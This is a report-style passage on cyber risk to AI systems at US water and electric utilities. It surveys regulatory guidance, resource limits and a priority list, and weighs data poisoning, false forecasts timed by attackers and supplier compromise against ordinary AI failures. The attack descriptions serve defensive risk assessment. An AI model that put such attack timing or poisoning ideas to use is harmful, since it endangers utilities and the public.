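US water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their operations, including their electronic and automated systems, and prepare an emergency response plan. They must review both every five years. For systems serving up to 49,999 people, the latest assessments were due in June 2026 and the plans are due at the end of December. A model used to schedule pumps or guide dosing belongs in the assessment, although the law doesn't mention AI.

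In May 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic requirements of this law. Some had never changed default passwords. A year earlier, the EPA had told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and two water associations sued.

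In February 2024, the EPA, CISA and the FBI published a list of eight voluntary actions for water systems, including taking equipment off the public internet, changing default passwords, listing all devices and backing up systems. None is specific to AI, but all would make it harder for an attacker to reach the data an AI system uses.

NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning gives buyers and suppliers common terms for poisoning, altered inputs and theft of private information. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI to the general cybersecurity framework that many utilities already use. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

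A third NIST project adapts SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. One of these uses is a predictive model that an organisation trains on its own data, such as the distributor's forecaster. NERC used SP 800-53 as a benchmark for its roadmap, so a grid company that follows the catalogue may find later changes to the CIP standards easier to meet.

### Staff, money and bargaining power

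Available figures suggest many small utilities could not carry out all this advice. The industry's coordinating council surveyed 606 US water and wastewater utilities in 2021. Only about 31% had identified all their networked OT devices, and about 45% spent less than 1% of their budget on OT security. The survey is old and was voluntary. Still, a utility that doesn't know what equipment it has can't easily judge what an AI supplier connects to.

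Electric utilities have similar problems. The industry ranked a shortage of security staff ninth in NERC's survey, twice as high as attacks on AI. Congress provided $250 million over five years for cybersecurity at rural and municipal electric utilities. If the roughly 2,900 cooperatives and public power utilities had shared it equally, each would have received about $17,000 a year, far less than one security specialist costs.

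Contract advice also takes time to follow. Suppose a utility has 40 software suppliers and needs three days to question each one and check the answers. Reviewing them all would take one of its two IT employees 120 working days, or 24 weeks full-time. The utility could save most of that time by starting with the few suppliers that can reach OT or hold network diagrams.

There is much less evidence about bargaining power. CISA tells utilities to "demand" transparency from suppliers, but doesn't explain what a small customer should do if the supplier refuses. CISA lists BP, five technology companies and unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations as contributors, so the advice may reflect the position of larger buyers.

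Small utilities can gain some influence over suppliers by buying together. If 30 cooperatives use the same contract, the supplier negotiates once and risks losing 30 customers. The cooperatives can also share the cost of an independent review. NERC has asked its supply-chain group for guidance on judging suppliers' security assurances, which should help utilities that can't inspect a supplier themselves.

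### Whether lighter rules speed up adoption

A utility subject to fewer rules has less to prove to an auditor, so it might move to the cloud and adopt AI sooner. Some evidence supports this for cloud-based control systems. Folkerth reports that some smaller companies already run their power plants from cloud-based control centres. Energy Central describes a handful of low-impact control centres in the cloud, while utilities with stricter duties hesitate even to store information there. ERCOT's limited ability to use cloud services fits this pattern.

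These companies can outgrow the lighter rules. Suppose one operates 30 solar farms of 45 megawatts each, or 1,350 megawatts in total. If it takes on four more in the same region, it reaches 1,530 megawatts and passes the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a medium-impact control centre. It would then have to fit its cloud system to standards written for devices on its own premises. Folkerth says some companies are now crossing this threshold.

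However, small companies also have other reasons to choose the cloud. A company with two IT employees, for example, may prefer a hosted service whatever the rules say. Nobody appears to have compared similar utilities under different rules. Companies just above and below the 1,500-megawatt threshold would make a useful comparison because they probably have similar budgets and staff.

The claim is weaker for AI. Many of the best-known projects belong to large companies such as Entergy, Southern California Edison and PG&E, which have more data, money and specialists. Many of their tools analyse customers' meter data or search manuals, so NERC's control-system rules hardly restrict them. Small utilities may still acquire AI early without planning to if a supplier adds it to software they already use, but light regulation would not be the cause.

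### Priorities for a utility with few security staff

This order starts with the weaknesses that attackers are known to have used and leaves most AI-specific work until later.

1. Take PLCs and other control devices off the public internet and replace default passwords. Both steps are on the 2024 water list from the EPA, CISA and the FBI.
2. Require a second proof of identity for remote access, as NERC recommends for low-impact grid systems. Do the same for cloud accounts.
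3. List all devices and outside connections, which the water list also recommends. Include every AI component and whatever depends on it, as CISA advises.
4. Back up PLC programs and settings, another step on the water list, and practise working without them. The Day Without Automation exercise in the guide by Culler and colleagues is a cheap way to start.
5. Send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system a way in, and decide when staff should switch to the fallback. Both come from CISA's AI guidance.
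6. Add CISA's contract terms when an agreement comes up for renewal, beginning with suppliers that can reach OT.
7. If the utility trains its own models, sign the training data and check it before each training run, as the NSA sheet recommends.

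## Whether cyber interference is among the most serious AI risks for utilities

The priority list for a small utility puts protecting training data last, partly because nobody has confirmed an attack on a utility's AI system. That order could be wrong if such an attack, though rare, would do far more damage than ordinary AI failures such as design faults, drift and staff trusting a model too much. Whether cyber interference is among the most serious AI risks depends on how likely and how harmful each kind of failure is, and on what "serious" means.

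### The argument for a high ranking

The argument combines four premises that different authors have put forward:

1. An attacker can choose the worst moment.
2. Utilities share suppliers and models, so one compromise can reach many of them.
3. False outputs can look plausible, which delays discovery.
4. Physical harm may follow.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build the first premise into their two scenarios for electricity utilities. In both, a highly capable group breaks in well before it intends to act, then waits for an international crisis. Timing can make a big difference. Suppose the example distributor has so little spare capacity on four days a year that a false forecast could lead to an overload. An error on a random day has a 1.1% chance of falling on one of them, so an attacker who can pick the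 day is about 91 times as likely to hit one.

But accidental errors also tend to come at bad times, because forecasting models are usually least accurate in extreme weather, which strains the network. If 20% of the model's serious errors fell on those four days, the attacker's advantage would shrink to a factor of five. The attacker also has to stay undetected until the right day, and the attack can fail, as the attempt to destroy data at the large Polish heat plant did.

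Thapa and colleagues accept the second premise, warning that a compromise anywhere in the AI supply chain, from data labelling to software updates, can create "common-mode risk", in which otherwise independent organisations fail for the same reason. This is plausible for utilities that buy the same forecasts or use the same device platform. It applies less to a model that a utility trains on its own records and runs on its own server.

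Accidents can also spread through a shared supplier, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024, which weakens this premise. Widespread trouble may not even need a shared supplier. Stewart and colleagues list an operational risk, separate from attacks, in which AI systems respond in unison and destabilise the grid's frequency or voltage. They also cite a RAND study that found grid operators could make mismatched decisions if only some of them had AI assistance.

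Thapa and colleagues also hold the third premise and illustrate it with a control-room scenario. Research on false data injection supports it more directly, since some simulated attacks passed the standard checks about as often as genuine data. Accidental errors can also stay hidden for a long time, as ERCOT's price anomalies showed.

An attacker also faces a trade-off between secrecy and harm. If the distributor's forecast is 40% too low, engineers will find out the next day, when the real load arrives. A forecast 3% too low might escape notice for months but would rarely cause an overload. The attacker does best by keeping the forecast within its normal range of error until one critical day, which requires the timing described in the first premise.

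In support of the fourth premise, Stewart and colleagues warn that wrong decisions by AI in protective relays or fault isolation could lead to cascading outages, in which one failure overloads the next part of the grid. This is the most serious outcome in the argument, but few utilities use AI for these tasks. The premise is much weaker when AI produces a forecast or a maintenance list, because an error there causes harm only if a person acts on it and other safeguards fail.

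### The case for ordinary failures

Ordinary faults can happen at any utility that uses AI, because they don't require an attacker. Stewart and colleagues explain that a model can drift as the grid changes, operators can lose the ability to interpret its decisions, and staff who rely on it may stop making the manual checks that would reveal a hidden fault. They also point out that no standard method exists for testing whether AI is safe for the grid under all conditions.

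Such faults are probably more frequent than attacks, but the evidence is thin, and nobody appears to have published a rate for either. Ordinary faults are easier to measure. Stewart and colleagues recommend running a new system alongside human decision-makers for some months before acting on its output. They suggest that a utility might automate a specific function once the AI's recommendations have been correct, say, 99% of the time. At 24 recommendations a day, a 1% error rate would mean about one mistake every four days. The trial would provide almost no evidence about attacks, because an attacker has little reason to interfere with a system whose output nobody acts on.

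A second objection is that most utility AI only advises people, and protective equipment limits the harm when they act on bad advice. This is a strong objection to claims that interference could cause explosions or regional blackouts, but a weaker one to claims that it could cause financial loss, needless local outages or low reserves.

Attackers also have easier targets than models, as the incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed. Even the sophisticated attackers in Murray and colleagues' utility scenarios enter through a flaw in the utility's remote-access equipment, move from the office network to the control systems and open the breakers, ignoring the utility's AI.

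This is probably the best argument against a high ranking today, but it could weaken. As utilities fix their passwords and disconnect exposed devices, the routes that are easy now will become harder. More models will also gain control of equipment. Ease of access also matters less to an attacker who wants to stay hidden or to affect many utilities through one supplier.

The two kinds of failure overlap as well. A badly configured cloud account is an ordinary mistake until someone exploits it.

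### Official lists and forecasts

On 29 April 2024, the US Department of Energy released an initial assessment of AI's benefits and risks for critical energy infrastructure (DOE (2024)). According to Dark Reading's *Feds*, it sorted the risks into four broad categories:

- unintentional failures
- adversarial attacks against AI
- hostile applications of AI
- compromise of the AI supply chain

Cyber interference covers the second category and deliberate cases of the fourth. The AI-assisted break-in in Monterrey belongs in the third. The Department of Homeland Security used three categories at about the same time: attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures of design or implementation. Neither list is a ranking, but Dark Reading's article described failures of design and implementation as "far more likely to cause headaches" than attacks, without giving figures.

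Government assessments at the time were also weak on likelihood. Federal agencies had to assess AI risks in the infrastructure sectors they oversee, using a template from Homeland Security and CISA. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that even the template's August 2024 revision didn't fully address how likely a risk was to occur. Without likelihoods, a list of possible harms isn't enough to decide which risk should get money first.

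Later rankings measure slightly different things. NERC's *2025 ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025) includes a survey in which industry respondents chose their top five risks to the North American grid. Cybersecurity vulnerabilities came second, behind the changing mix of power sources and equipment. Poor governance of AI and disruption of cloud services appeared only among the risks that respondents added themselves. The report itself treats five broad areas of risk, including security, as equally serious. Cybersecurity's high rank in the survey covers attacks of every kind, so it is weak evidence about attacks on AI. In NERC's later survey, which listed attacks on AI separately, they ranked near the bottom.

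Gartner (2026), a technology research company, predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause might be a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal. In Gartner's example, a badly configured model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions.

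Gartner's announcement gives no probability and doesn't explain how the company reached its prediction. The prediction is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single shutdown in any G20 country would fulfil it. If the G20's 19 member countries had equal and independent risks, a 3.6% chance in each would give a 50% chance of at least one shutdown. Gartner's example also assumes that AI can disconnect customers by itself, which most utility AI can't do.

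Gartner recommends a secure override for authorised operators, tests on a full-scale simulation of the real system, and monitoring that can reverse a bad change. All three would also help against attackers, so a utility can adopt them without first deciding how cyber interference ranks among AI risks. A full-scale simulation is probably too expensive for a small utility, but an override doesn't have to be.

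### Idaho National Laboratory's ratings

Stewart and colleagues rated how much harm could result from attacks on 11 uses of AI in the electricity industry. They started with ten types of attack from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. These include altered inputs, poisoned data, stolen models, supply-chain attacks and altered outputs.

For each use, they judged the possible effects of each attack on nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, safety, damage to equipment, privacy, cost and whether staff could still understand the system. They gave each use an overall colour, from green for the lowest consequences to red for the highest. They also rated some uses by the consequences of not adopting AI. The table combines the two sets of ratings.

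| Use of AI | Example of an attack's effect | Consequences of an attack | Consequences of not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | False temperature or vibration readings lead staff to miss a repair | Lowest | Low |
| Checking models and their shared data store | Mislabelled data leads staff to accept a bad model | Moderate | Not rated |
| Fault location | False signals hide the true location and delay repairs | Moderate to high | High (rated as fault detection) |
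| Autonomous grid control | False frequency data splits the grid or reconnects it wrongly | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous control is the only use in the table where an attack is rated worse than having no AI. For fault location, the ratings favour adoption because slow manual searches could prolong outages and leave a fallen line undetected in a wildfire area. A utility that avoided all AI because of possible attacks would therefore accept other risks.

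The ratings reflect the judgement of the paper's four authors, who warn that a "moderate" use at one utility may be "high" at another. The ratings cover only consequences, so a red rating doesn't mean an attack is likely. The detailed descriptions also contain apparent mistakes. For example, the row for cybersecurity monitoring describes false thermostat data, which belongs with managing customers' electricity use.

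Some of the examples don't involve an attacker. OWASP defines "model skewing" as a deliberate attack on training data, but Stewart and colleagues' example of it is field technicians whose mistaken feedback teaches a model to ignore certain faults. The ratings are therefore better evidence about which uses of AI are dangerous when they fail than about whether attacks are worse than accidents.

### A quantitative model of attackers who use AI

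Murray and colleagues estimated how AI changes the yearly cost of nine kinds of cyberattack. Their model concerns attackers who use AI, and the victim's own AI plays no part in it. Each estimate multiplies four numbers:

yearly cost = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The worked example is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. In the assumed baseline without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each successful attack causes about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. The next step is to estimate how each number would change if the attackers had AI that could solve certain cybersecurity test problems.

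Two of the nine scenarios concern electricity utilities:

| | Smaller utility | Larger utility |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7 to 9 million |
| Attack | Breakers open on feeders across several counties | Breakers open at about 30 heavily loaded substations |
| Effect | Tens of thousands lose power for hours or days | About a million lose power |

In both, the expected cost rose when attackers used the best AI available in autumn 2025. As the AI became more capable, the number of groups attacking large utilities rose relative to the number attacking small ones. However, successful attacks increased less for large utilities, so blackouts did not rise in proportion to attempted attacks.

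These results are very uncertain. Nine human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario. For the utility scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. For ransomware, where they compared both methods, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. If the simulated experts were equally cautious about utilities, the utility estimates are too low, but nobody has tested this.

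With the AI of autumn 2025, even the simulated experts' 90% range for the yearly cost of ransomware ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. Ransomware is common, so there is far more data on it than on sabotage of a power grid. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't model how defenders would respond and that their method handles rare catastrophes poorly. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

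Adapting the method to attacks on a utility's own AI would be even harder. With no confirmed cases, the starting values for attackers and attempts would be close to zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. Murray and colleagues describe this problem for new kinds of attack in general. Analysts would have to choose the starting values with almost no evidence, and those choices would largely determine the estimate.

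### Twenty utilities and one supplier

People can agree on the facts and still rank the risks differently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Twenty utilities buy forecasting models from the same supplier. Each utility has an independent 1% chance a year of a serious AI fault. The supplier has a 0.1% chance a year of a compromise that affects all twenty.

An average of 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 utilities have a fault each year, and the compromise affects an average of 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. The chance that at least one utility has a fault in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

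| Measure | Independent faults | Supplier compromise | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any event in a year | 18% | 0.1% | Faults |
| Average number of utilities affected a year | 0.2 | 0.02 | Faults |
| Average yearly loss at $1 million per affected utility | $200,000 | $20,000 | Faults |
| Chance that four or more are affected in the same year | 0.004% | 0.1% | Compromise |
| Chance that all twenty are affected | Practically zero (10⁻⁴⁰) | 0.1% | Compromise |

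At three utilities, both risks are about 0.1%. With fewer utilities, faults are more likely than the compromise, and with more, they are less likely. The real gap is wider, because four faults in the same year would rarely happen on the same day.

The compromise could also have the higher average loss if twenty simultaneous failures cost more than twenty separate ones. Utilities often lend each other repair crews after a storm, but they can't if they all need their own. In this example, the two average losses are equal when a simultaneous failure costs $10 million per utility instead of $1 million. They are also equal if the cost stays at $1 million and the chance of a compromise is 1% instead of 0.1%, and nobody has the data to tell those two probabilities apart.

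A manager at one of the utilities might reasonably worry more about faults, which are ten times as likely to affect that utility, while a regulator responsible for all twenty has more reason to worry about the supplier.

But suppose the supplier also has a 0.5% chance a year of accidentally releasing a faulty update that affects all twenty utilities. This accident is five times as likely as the compromise and reaches as many utilities, so it ranks higher on every measure in the table. The widest failures, whether accidental or deliberate, come from the shared supplier.

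Timing could reverse this result. If all twenty utilities are short of capacity on the same four days a year, a one-day fault from an update at a random time has a 0.0055% chance a year of falling on one of those days. An attacker who can always choose the day has a 0.1% chance a year of hitting one, about 18 times higher. The two risks are equal if 20% of faulty updates cause errors on those days, perhaps because the faults appear only in extreme heat. The case for ranking attacks above accidents at a shared supplier therefore depends heavily on how well attackers can time their attacks.

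### How much authority the AI has

A wrong output causes an outage only if a person or system acts on it. The next table adds invented probabilities of that happening. They are higher for attacks because an attacker can design an output to look reasonable, whereas many accidental errors look absurd.

| What the AI may do | Chance that a fault causes an outage | Chance that an attack does | Average outages a year from faults | Average outages a year from the compromise | Outages expected if the compromise happens |
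|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise an engineer | 1% | 10% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2 of 20 |
| Control equipment within fixed limits | 10% | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 | 8 of 20 |
| Control equipment directly | 50% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.018 | 18 of 20 |

Giving an AI system more authority increases the risk from both faults and attacks. It also makes faults more important relative to attacks when risk is measured by average damage. Attackers can produce plausible errors, but this helps them most when a person checks the output. Without that check, an absurd error can do as much damage as a plausible one.

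Giving the AI more authority makes widespread outages much more likely after a compromise. If engineers at the twenty utilities check the forecast independently, a compromise has less than a one in 100,000 chance of causing outages at ten or more of them. If the AI controls equipment directly, a compromise is almost certain to cause outages at that many. Human checks therefore provide some protection against a shared failure even when each check is imperfect.

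That protection is much weaker if all twenty engineers check the forecast against the same supplier's weather data, so neighbouring utilities would do better to use different suppliers for this check.
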